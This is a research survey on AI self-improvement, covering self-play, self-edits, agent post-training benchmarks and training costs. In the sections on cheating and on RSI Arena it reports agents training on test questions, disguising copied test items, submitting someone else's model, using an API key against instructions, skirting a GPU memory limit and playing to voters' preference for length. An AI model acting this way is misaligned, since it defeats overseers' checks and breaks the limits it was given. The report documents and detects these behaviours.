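### Self-play on generated problems

Programs have learned checkers, backgammon and Go by playing themselves, with the rules of the game determining who won. In self-play for language models, one role usually invents problems and another solves them. Absolute Zero, from 2025, started from a pretrained model and used no tasks written by people. R-Zero, from the same year, rewarded the inventor for problems on which the solver was about 50 percent sure.

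In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated what keeps such a loop from failing. In their loop, an inventor writes a short Python program and a solver predicts its output. A filter runs each program twice and adds it to the training set only if it works and gives the same output both times. The researchers varied the rewards, switched the filter on and off, and repeated the test in a toy language whose programs always have one definite output.

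| What earns the solver a reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Toy language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the program's real output | 71% | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreeing with its own other attempts | 67% | under 1% | 18–38% |
| *Accuracy before training* | *14%* | *14%* | *53%* |

The solver learned even when it was rewarded only for agreeing with itself, as long as the filter was on. When the filter was off, the Python training set filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, and the solver learned nothing useful even from a reward based on the real output. In these experiments, checking the problems mattered more than checking the answers. The warning about majority votes therefore needs qualifying, because such votes can work for a while if every question has a definite answer that the model tends to find.

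The inventor can also fail by writing problems that are solvable but useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a mathematical proof. They had a model with 7 billion weights work on 3,323 theorems. For each theorem it has not yet proved, the model invents a simpler related theorem, then makes eight attempts at both. The inventor's reward is highest for problems that the solver solves only occasionally, and zero for impossible ones. A third copy of the model, the guide, multiplies that reward by a score for relevance and clarity. Without the guide, more than 80 percent of the invented theorems ended up with long conclusions made of statements joined by "or".

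After 200 rounds the model had solved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights. But the larger model had only four tries at each theorem, while the small one had made about 1,600 at each it hadn't solved. Stronger evidence comes from 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved with the same checker. Self-play solved almost 10 percent of them, though it used about twice as many attempts. Most of the gain came from tying invented problems to unsolved ones. The guide raised the projected final success rate only from 65.5 to 67.1 percent.

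### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In STaR and self-play, people design the training step and the model supplies the examples. SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed at MIT, hands over more of the design. The model reads a new passage or puzzle and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes also settings such as the learning rate. One round goes like this:

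1. The model writes several self-edits for each passage.
2. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program fine-tunes the original model on the self-edits whose copies did best, so that it writes more like them.

A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 32.7 percent of questions about a passage before any training and 33.5 percent after training on the passage itself. Training on statements it had derived from the passage raised the score to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of SEAL, which teaches the model to write better training data, called self-edits, the score reached 47.0 percent. This was slightly above the 46.3 percent from data written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, the benefit of learning to write self-edits shrank from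 7.3 points to 2.8.

For visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own data transformations and training settings. The share of these self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20 to 72.5 percent. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. With the best settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

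SEAL is slow because every self-edit needs its own small training job, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Fifty passages with five self-edits each take two to three hours if the jobs run one after another. Later edits also gradually erase what the model learned from earlier ones. In addition, each passage has to come with questions and reference answers.

People also wrote SEAL's templates, the instructions for what kind of data to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write these too. The best version beat one human template but peaked at 45.1 percent, against 50.3 percent for the strongest human template. The model's templates also quickly became very similar to each other. Other researchers have since given agents the larger job of designing a complete training recipe.

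### Can a model exceed its source?

A common objection to self-training is that a model can't learn anything from itself that it doesn't already contain. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, supports one version of this objection. It implies that nothing computed from a set of observations can carry more information about the outside world than the observations did. A model that trains on its own essays, for example, will not discover the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

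A model may not be able to produce in one try everything that follows from what it knows. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical of self-improvement in language models, use the example of factoring. The factors of a large number follow from the number itself, yet finding them may take an enormous computation, while anyone can check them with one multiplication. Many problems in mathematics and programming are also hard to solve but easy to check. Solving them takes search, and when answers can be checked quickly, a rare success can become a training example that helps a later model succeed routinely.

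In these domains, a model can learn to solve problems that it almost never solved before, so the objection is wrong in the sense that matters for progress. The Lean experiment is good evidence, because problems the model invented helped it find the extra solutions, though about 90 percent of the 1,346 hardest theorems stayed unsolved. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that self-play can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially if the theorems are well enough connected. How far real mathematics meets that condition is an open question.

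### Where reliable checks are missing

Chen and colleagues rank checks by how far people can trust them. Proof checkers come first, followed by running the code, judgements by trained models, and finally a model's own confidence. They observe that the strongest self-improvement results come from checks at the top of this list. Most systems also use checks near the top. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), 69 percent of 45 self-improving systems worked towards a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. These included systems that reported results in science.

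Creative writing and open conversation have no correct answer to check against. Human ratings help, but they are expensive, and a model can learn to mislead its raters. In robotics and laboratory science, physical tests can check a model's output, though the results are often slow and noisy. Part of AI research is easy to check because code runs or fails and benchmarks return scores. It is harder to check whether a research question was a good choice, which is one reason people still do much of the choosing. Models are poor substitutes so far. SoundnessBench had twelve leading models assess 1,099 research proposals and found the models consistently too optimistic.

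Even on a good test, luck slightly inflates the score of the best of four checkpoints, and the inflation grows when a loop keeps choosing between versions on the same problems. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) consider a loop that tries 99 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the chance errors are independent, the loop accepts about four changes on average, and the reported score rises by 2.5 standard deviations. On a test of 200 problems with a standard deviation of about seven problems, that is an apparent gain of 17 problems, which would disappear on fresh problems.

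The same audit covers 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Sixty percent reported results on tasks they had not used for selection, and 22 percent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the outcomes. An AI assistant did much of the classification and made many mistakes, but a sample that people classified gave even lower figures, 45 and 14 percent. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improver itself had got better, but only four tested this directly, by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget.

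## How well AI agents train other models

Since early 2026, researchers have tested whether agents can handle all of post-training. They give an agent a base model, a goal and a fixed amount of computing time, and the agent has to find data, write the training code and choose which checkpoint to submit.

### PostTrainBench and its first scores

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) is the standard experiment of this kind. It gives the agent one of four small open base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and one of seven tests. The tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), calling software functions (BFCL), creative writing and health advice. The agent has ten hours on one H100 and an internet connection, but no starter code, training data or human help. The agent's overall score covers all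 28 pairs of model and test.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on the coding benchmark HumanEval. The untrained model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent downloaded a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the job hit a time limit with 38 percent of the training done. A few trial steps at the start would have shown that training was too slow to finish in time. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7 percent of the problems. A last run with 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3 percent.

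| What took the tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models as they are | 7.5 |
| Models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Base models shown a few worked examples, with no training | 18.1 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained models | 51.1 |

Rank and colleagues weight each test by 1 / (official score − base score), so a test counts more when official post-training brings a smaller gain. GPQA, with a gain of 28 points, counts three times as much as BFCL, with a gain of 84.

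Much of the first agents' improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scores 8.5 percent on GPQA, well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Showing the base models a few worked examples lifts their average to 18.1 without changing any weights, and only five of the 22 agents in the first ranking beat that. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily with ordinary fine-tuning, and to need harder methods such as distillation or reinforcement learning to approach 50.

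Developers and agents each have an advantage when their models are compared. Developers use thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour) and a team of specialists for official post-training. But they need a single model that can chat, write code and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent trains a separate model for each test. That narrower goal explains the agents' few wins. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's release, but a model trained for ten hours on function calls is probably worse at most other things.

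### Locus and the human baseline

Scores on *PostTrainBench* rose quickly. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference held in the summer, the best agent scored 27.9. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reports in issue 468 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that Claude Opus 5 then scored 34.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8. Locus, research software from the startup Intology, reached 44.7 using Opus 5, so the software around the model added more than ten points. Intology says the PostTrainBench researchers verified this result and checked it for cheating.

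Intology also ran Locus without the ten-hour limit. Using more than 4,000 H100-hours, Locus scored 51.6, about two points above the official Qwen3-1.7B release, which *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists at 49.4. Its margin over the human baseline of 51.1 is smaller because that baseline is an average over four official models, including Qwen3-1.7B.

The two sides also used more similar amounts of compute this time. Training one base model for all seven tests on the standard budget takes at most 70 H100-hours. If Intology's figure covers the same seven tests, Locus used over 50 times that much, which is in the range of an official post-training run. Locus matched people's scores with roughly comparable compute, but its job was easier because it still trained a specialist model for each test. Clark expected an agent to score above 51.1 on the standard benchmark before the end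 of 2026.

### How agents cheat, and how judges catch them

In PostTrainBench, the agent is told which test its model will take, and the questions are public, so training on them is the easiest way to get a high score. Rank and colleagues forbid training on the test questions, changing the test program, and submitting a different model. After each run, a language model checks the agent's code and data scripts for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the base model's score.

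In one batch of runs, the judge raised 23 flags across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, with a comment in its code that the purpose was to "overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copies harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 failed to train Qwen3-1.7B, so it submitted Qwen's own post-trained version instead and noted this in the script.

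GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke its instructions by using an outside model to write training examples. It had a key to OpenAI's paid service because some of the tests need a model to mark the answers, and it was told not to use the key for anything else. Two and a half hours into the run, the agent noted this rule and switched to public data. Around the seventh hour, after a string of garbled results, it used the key to generate the examples. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see, in which case the violation wasn't deliberate.

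Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three newer models, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, on three of the tests. The results either varied widely between runs or involved contamination, such as training on test questions, so the researchers went back to Opus 4.6.

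A judge can also miss violations or raise false alarms. BFCL's test questions are in a public file labelled "train", so an agent that uses them may have made an honest mistake. Other public datasets contain problems derived from HumanEval, which are harder to detect. Auditing every run also takes a lot of work. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) has agents train a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images, sound and video, and its integrity audit covers one run in three.

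### What structured tools add

AutoTrainess gives an agent tools for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. The tools encode the habits of experienced engineers. For example, the agent has to check how the test presents its questions before formatting any data, and do a small trial run before a long one. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 scored 23.2 with a plain command line and 26.9 with the tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained twice as much, rising from 12.1 to 19.6.

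Yu and colleagues then removed one tool at a time, using only Qwen3-4B as the base model. The score was 32.6 with all the tools and 26.7 with only the plain command line. Without the evaluation tool, the score fell to 24.0, and the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6 to 22.8 percent. Without the training tool, it fell to 20.2. The training tool sets where finished models are saved, and without it the evaluation commands often pointed to the wrong place. An incomplete set of tools can evidently be worse than none, although chance may explain part of a gap measured on a single base model.

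*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the agent. The system runs the jobs, scores the checkpoints, removes test questions from incoming data and keeps a shared record of every experiment, but it does not tell the agents how to do research. Earlier versions had forms and an approval step for each experiment, which Zhou and colleagues found held stronger agents back.

In one experiment, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents with eight GPUs each were asked to turn Qwen3-4B-Base into a single general-purpose model. They worked as a team for 104 hours, without advice from people or answers from any outside model, and the run cost about $12,000 in total. The agents could see the scores on six tests but did not know about a second set of tests, which covered the same skills with different questions.

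| | Base model | Agents' model | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the agents could see | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Hidden tests | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

This is stronger evidence than Locus's score, because one model had to do everything and the hidden tests rule out gains from memorising questions. The agents' model roughly matched the official release but did not beat it, scoring 66.1 against 66.4 with the settings the agents used during the campaign.

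The agents reached this level by combining known methods. They fine-tuned on public examples of reasoning, used reinforcement learning, averaged the weights of different checkpoints and trained the model on its own better answers. After the first 21 hours, every new best model combined the training of several agents. But all four agents settled on the same public dataset within an hour of starting and tried few alternatives. They caught problems with the length and format of their data but rarely checked whether its answers were correct.

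The ban on outside models was also only partly effective, because stronger models had generated much of the public data. Qwen's developers similarly distilled their small models from their own larger ones. An agent that trains a new frontier model has no stronger model to distill from.

### Reinforcement learning and changes of plan

When agents can choose the training method, they nearly always pick supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. This requires more infrastructure, because the model must generate new attempts and a checker must score them throughout the run. In the first PostTrainBench runs, only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, and always after a stage of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 tried it in 33 percent of its tasks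 and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent.

Agent² RL-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, tests this skill in isolation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) describes the task: the agent has to design, write, debug and run a reinforcement-learning pipeline in a fixed workspace and on a fixed budget. The benchmark also covers cases where the model learns from live interaction, according to *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye et al., 2026). Athanor's agents show that a team of agents can use reinforcement learning well. One of them changed how the model generates its attempts, and the change became part of the winning recipe. But those agents started with working reinforcement-learning code and a system to run their jobs.

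An agent that has started with fine-tuning has to change its plan to use reinforcement learning, and agents hardly ever do. Lim and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and two other institutions, separate an agent's strategy (the training method, the source of the data and the order of the stages) from its execution, which includes formatting, settings and debugging. Let *B* be the best score that any strategy could reach, *B*₁ the best that the agent's first strategy could reach, and *A* the score the agent gets. If the agent never changes strategy,

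*B* − *A* = (*B* − *B*₁) + (*B*₁ − *A*)

Suppose the seating-problem model could score at most 55 percent with fine-tuning on worked solutions and at most 70 percent with reinforcement learning. An agent that uses only fine-tuning and gets the model to 52 percent is 18 points short of the best possible score. Its choice of strategy accounts for 15 of those points, and better execution could recover only the other three.

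Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 PostTrainBench runs. In 438 of them the agent never started a training job, which fits poorly with their description of agents as reliable executors. In the rest, agents usually trained several times, but they changed strategy between one job and the next only 2.1 percent of the time (74 of 3,557). The opening strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code started by training all the weights in 72 percent of its runs, while Codex started with adapters or similar shortcuts in 90 percent.

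The researchers then tried three remedies on Opus 4.6, with Qwen3-1.7B as the model to train:

- **More experience.** They gave the agent an experiment journal, a library of training recipes and a second agent that diagnosed checkpoints. The agent then closed 75 percent of the gap to the official model instead of 49 percent. It followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about details and none of its 21 suggestions to change strategy. On HumanEval it wrote a reinforcement-learning script and never ran it.
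- **More thinking.** The agent with these aids used up to nine times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On AIME, the hardest test, about 14 million extra tokens solved one more problem.
- **A human decision.** A person told the agent, halfway through, to switch to another strategy. From the same checkpoint and with the same time left, this beat the agent's own continuation on all three tests, by up to 17.4 points.

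The last comparison is persuasive because the two branches differed only in the instruction. It shows that the agent could carry out a better plan, but not that it could have chosen one, because the person made that choice too. *TrainExplorer* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds that agents often change the data and the training settings in the same experiment, so they can't tell which change helped. It proposes assigning planning, execution and the analysis of results to separate agents.

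### RSI Arena: ten agents, one base model and human votes

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on a task closer to what AI companies do, turning a raw model into an assistant that people want to use. From September 29 to October 5, 2026, ten leading models each post-trained the same base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls, and all ten shared a cluster of 64 GPUs.

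The agents were told to produce the strongest possible model, without being given a specific test, so that they had no particular score to game. Huang and colleagues found no agent training on test data. GPT-6 Astra and MiMo-V2.6-Pro found test questions in their own training sets and removed them unprompted, and Astra twice restarted training from the base model without those questions.

The researchers compared each result with NVIDIA Instruct, the company's own post-trained version. For each test they calculated the share of the gap that the agent had closed:

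*g* = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base model)

If the base model scores 20, NVIDIA's version 60 and the agent's model 50, then *g* is 75 percent. The table gives the median *g* over the 12 capability tests on which NVIDIA's version beats the base model by more than ten points. The last column is a rating from human votes, where a 100-point lead means people are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64 percent of the time.

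| Agent | GPU-hours used | Gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
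| *NVIDIA Instruct* | | *100%* | *1,094* |

All ten agents produced a working assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning on public data. Six then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, when its model got 59 of 60 questions right on a test the agent had written. People still preferred that model to two others trained with about 50 times as much compute. The agents that used more compute lost a lot of it to engineering trouble, so this result doesn't mean the extra compute was useless.

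Some of these problems were ordinary. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. Step 5 Preview could not submit its best checkpoint because it had cancelled the job that produced it. The base model had never learned the marker that ends an answer, so every agent had to train its model to use it. The agents also interfered with each other. Their jobs reserved so much memory that GPUs sat idle, and the organisers had to set a limit of 64 gigabytes per GPU. One minute later, Grok 4.7 stayed within the limit while reserving more memory, by changing its evaluation jobs from one GPU and 80 gigabytes to two GPUs and 120 gigabytes.

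For the human ratings, visitors to a conference and a website asked a question, read two anonymous answers and voted. The longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner, so the ratings in the table correct for length and formatting. Without the correction, NVIDIA Instruct leads Astra's model by 1,182 to 1,161. With it, the two tie, but the correction probably removes some of the credit for fuller answers along with the benefit of padding, so the tie depends on how much of the extra length was useful. NVIDIA's model was also not at its strongest, because its reasoning mode was switched off to match as closely as possible how the agents' models answer.

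The test scores and the voters' rankings matched only in part. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long chains of reasoning, and the model scored 66.7 on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7 for NVIDIA Instruct. But voters ranked Muse Spark's model eighth of ten, partly because it sometimes used up its word limit before reaching an answer.

In a second stage, from October 10 to 13, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model, including people's questions, both answers and the votes. It had three more days and 500 more GPU-hours to improve the model. Eight of the ten models narrowed their corrected gap to NVIDIA Instruct, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. DeepSeek's model, which had come last because its answers were too short, gained 172 points as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens.

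Astra's model raised its share of the capability gap from 76 to 87 percent, but the median change across the agents was only 2 points. Changes in test scores had no clear relation to changes in human ratings. The agents also had extra time and compute in this stage, so the experiment can't isolate the value of the votes. In a short extra round at the end, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of 65 direct comparisons with Astra's model and lost 18.

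Some agents studied the voters as much as the model they were training. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers. The instructions didn't mention safety, and safety results were mixed. The model trained by MiniMax rose in the human ratings but worsened from 2.6 to 24.5 on a test of harmful help (lower is better), while the one trained by DeepSeek improved on both.

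### RSI-Dojo: teaching agents to train models

The weights of the agents described so far did not change, but Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to be better at post-training. To get many practice tasks, they built a program that searches research papers from major conferences and a library of existing tests for datasets it can turn into training exercises. The program found 547 candidates and got 315 to run. The researchers then dropped those that gave unreliable scores or failed to separate a strong model from a weak one, leaving 281 tasks, which they call RSI-Dojo.

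Leading models then worked on these tasks for up to five hours each. Gao and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent cheated, showed poor working habits or failed to improve the model it was training. They distilled the leading models' practical skill into two smaller agents by fine-tuning them on the 324 sessions that were kept. On PostTrainBench, the agent with 9 billion parameters rose from 7.7 to 16.5, and the one with 35 billion rose from 13.1 to 30.0. The larger agent scored about the same as GLM-5.2 (29.5) and below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (36.4).

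Zheng and colleagues applied a similar method to an agent that was already strong. They collected 350 complete training runs, each of which had closed more than half of the gap between a base model and its official version. A successful run can still contain bad decisions, so they had GLM-5.3 identify and grade the individual decisions in each run. They then fine-tuned the same model, GLM-5.3, with the loss

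*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | everything before it)

where *x*ₜ is a token in the record of a run. The switch *m*ₜ is 1 if the token belongs to a message in which every decision passed, and 0 otherwise. GLM-5.3 still reads the bad decisions, so it can follow what happened next, but it does not learn to imitate them.

On six tasks from a newer version of PostTrainBench, GLM-5.3 scored 36.6 before this training, 45.6 after training on whole runs, and 48.2 when the switch left out the bad decisions. Training on whole runs therefore accounted for 9 of the 11.6 points gained. These scores aren't directly comparable with Locus's 44.7, because they come from training a single target model, Qwen3-4B, and the training data overlapped somewhat with HumanEval.

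### What the tests leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the agent trains a model much weaker than itself. The best model GPT-6 Astra produced in RSI Arena is a good small assistant, but it could not do Astra's work as a trainer. Luna was likewise much weaker than Sol, the model that worked on it. Huang and colleagues note that the models doing the research remained unchanged, so the experiment did not close the self-improvement loop. Matching an official release is also easier than going beyond it, because the methods and much of the data are already public.

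The October 2026 audit of self-improvement research by Chen and colleagues separates five claims: that the final system is better, that the gains add up over rounds, that the process works again when someone reruns it, that the improver itself has got better, and that its gains grow over time. PostTrainBench and Athanor mainly support the first claim. RSI Arena supports it too, but each agent ran only once, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether any of them would succeed again.

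To show that an improver has got better, a study must compare the old and new improvers directly, starting both from the same system with the same budget. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test, and only four of the audited studies ran one. Comparing a process that can change with one that stays fixed is not enough, because a better result could come from either a better improver or a better starting point.

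RSI-Dojo and RSI-Prime come close to meeting this standard. Both give the agent the same base models and limits before and after its own training, and the trained agent produces better models. But people designed the training that improved the agents, and each project reports only one round. For recursive self-improvement, the improved GLM-5.3 would have to produce the next GLM, and that model would have to be better still at training models. The fifth claim needs a series of such swap tests, with gains that grow from one round to the next.

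The benchmarks also test only the work that comes after pretraining. *No Second Run* (2026), by the Chinese groups SII and Xinxu AI, describes what changes when agents help train a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch. A PostTrainBench agent can try a training recipe, check the score and try another. A full pretraining run takes months, and most projects can afford only one. An early score is a poor guide, because a developer can raise it in ways that leave the model harder to improve later.

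The project therefore gave its agents smaller problems, where they could test solutions with few resources. They built parts of the data pipeline, searched for useful websites and traced odd readings in the training logs to their causes. In about a month, agents and engineers resolved five faults that spanned data, software and training settings. The average score after one trillion tokens of training rose from 47.8 in a first trial to 56.8 in the main run. Both the data and the recipe changed between the two, so the agents' share of that gain can't be determined. People still ran the project, in separate teams for data, infrastructure, training and evaluation.

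## What training costs in compute and money

Whether a developer can repeat a training run depends mostly on its price. Three short formulas estimate the price of almost any run to within a factor of two or three, which is close enough to tell who could afford it.

### From weights and tokens to dollars

A dense model uses all its weights on every token. To train one, the computer does about six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token:

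*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. Two of the six operations come from running the text forwards through the network, where each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards, because the program calculates how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on each weight. With an adapter, most weights stay fixed and the total drops to about four. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, *N* counts only the weights in use. For the Nemotron model in RSI Arena, *N* is therefore 3 billion, although the model has 30 billion weights.

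Two more formulas turn FLOP into money:

processor-hours = *C* / (achieved FLOP per second × 3,600)

cost = processor-hours × price per hour

During training, chips run well below the manufacturer's rated speed. An H100 can in theory do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that most training uses. In a well-run job it does about 4 × 10¹⁴, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other processors.

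PostTrainBench allows ten hours on one H100, which costs $20 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. That provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train a model with 4 billion weights on 600 million tokens. The counting example takes far less compute. If its 6,000 solutions are each 500 tokens long and the model is trained on them twice, it processes 6 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, that takes 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 12 minutes of H100 time, and costs 40 cents.

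A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about seven million times as much compute as the ten-hour job. A dense model with 500 billion weights would reach that total after training on 33 trillion tokens. The run takes 69 million processor-hours, or 116 days on 25,000 processors, and costs $139 million.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, offers a check on the method. It has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formulas give 26 million processor-hours for that training, compared with the 31 million Meta reported.

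Two dollars an hour is somewhat low for 2026. In March, Rank and colleagues budgeted $2.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, which puts the ten-hour job at $25 to $30 and the 10²⁶ run at $174 million to $208 million. The bill for RSI Arena in October works out to about $3.20 an hour for a newer Nvidia chip. Anyone with a credit card can rent at these prices, but a company that rents tens of thousands of processors for months should pay less.

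The cost of a training run depends as much on how fast the chips run in practice as on their hourly price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that Chinese developers get 15 to 35 percent of their chips' theoretical speed in pretraining and fine-tuning. These chips, Nvidia's H800s, calculate as fast as H100s but have slower memory and connections. At those speeds and $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶-operation run would cost between $160 million and $374 million. Reinforcement learning uses processors even less efficiently, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them.

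### From a $28 adapter to GPT-4.5

The cheapest documented jobs come from RSI Arena. The model card that GPT-6 Astra wrote for its winning assistant lists 8.7 GPU-hours, or about $28, for the jobs that produced the final adapter. In the second stage, Astra improved that adapter with a job of 0.8 GPU-hours, or about $2.60 at the same hourly rate. Huang and colleagues did not check most of what the agents wrote in these cards, but the figures are plausible for an adapter trained on a few hundred thousand conversations.

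GLM-5.3 trained all of the Nemotron model's weights for about $3,000, which covered 932 GPU-hours and $45 of model calls. Athanor and Locus, the two agent systems that matched official releases, each used between 3,000 and a little over 4,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000 to $12,000.

Training a competitive model from scratch costs thousands of times more. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, each spent roughly $30 million in a year on the final training runs of all the models they released. MiniMax probably spent the most on a video model, Hailuo 02, at around $18 million, though Denain and Wu give a range of $5 million to $51 million.

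Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute was used to train the leading American models. That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year used under 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include some models that set new records. At the prices above, the final run for a model under that limit costs at most about $200 million. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the FLOP total includes post-training.

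In a reply to that post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute. Nesov also guesses that a larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be a billion H100-hours, or almost five years on 25,000 H100s, so a developer would need a far larger cluster, newer chips or both.

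GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, probably cost more to train than most of the 2026 Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Middle values of 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12 give a cost of about $390 million. The cost would be $130 million with all three inputs at the low end and $1.2 billion with all three at the high end.

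| Training job | Example | H100-hours or similar | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, final jobs only | GPT-6 Astra's assistant | 8.7 | $28 |
| Adapter, with all experiments | GPT-6 Astra's assistant | 761 | $2,700 |
| All the weights of a small open model | GLM-5.3's assistant | 932 | $3,000 |
| Small open model, to the level of its official release | Athanor's agents | 3,300 | $12,000 |
| One year of final runs at a smaller developer | MiniMax, Z.ai | – | $27–32 million |
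| 2026 frontier model | Most Claude models | under 69 million | under $208 million |
| Very large model of early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 180 million | $390 million |

The widest gap in this table is between $12,000 and $27 million. All the training runs that cost $12,000 or less start from a model that someone else pretrained and released for free.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Astra's adapter appears twice because the agent used 761 GPU-hours in total, but only 8.7 of them, about 1 percent, went into training the model it handed over. The agent spent the rest on recipes it rejected, tests, two restarts from the base model, and further training that never beat the checkpoint it had nominated on the second day.

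Companies show the same pattern on a larger scale, if less extremely. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
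| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remaining 77 to 90 percent paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. For every dollar of final training, MiniMax spent $4.40 on R&D compute in total and OpenAI spent $10.40. At those ratios, a company with a $139 million final run would spend $600 million to $1.4 billion on R&D compute in total. That total overstates the cost of a single model, because the company's experiments also help it develop later models.

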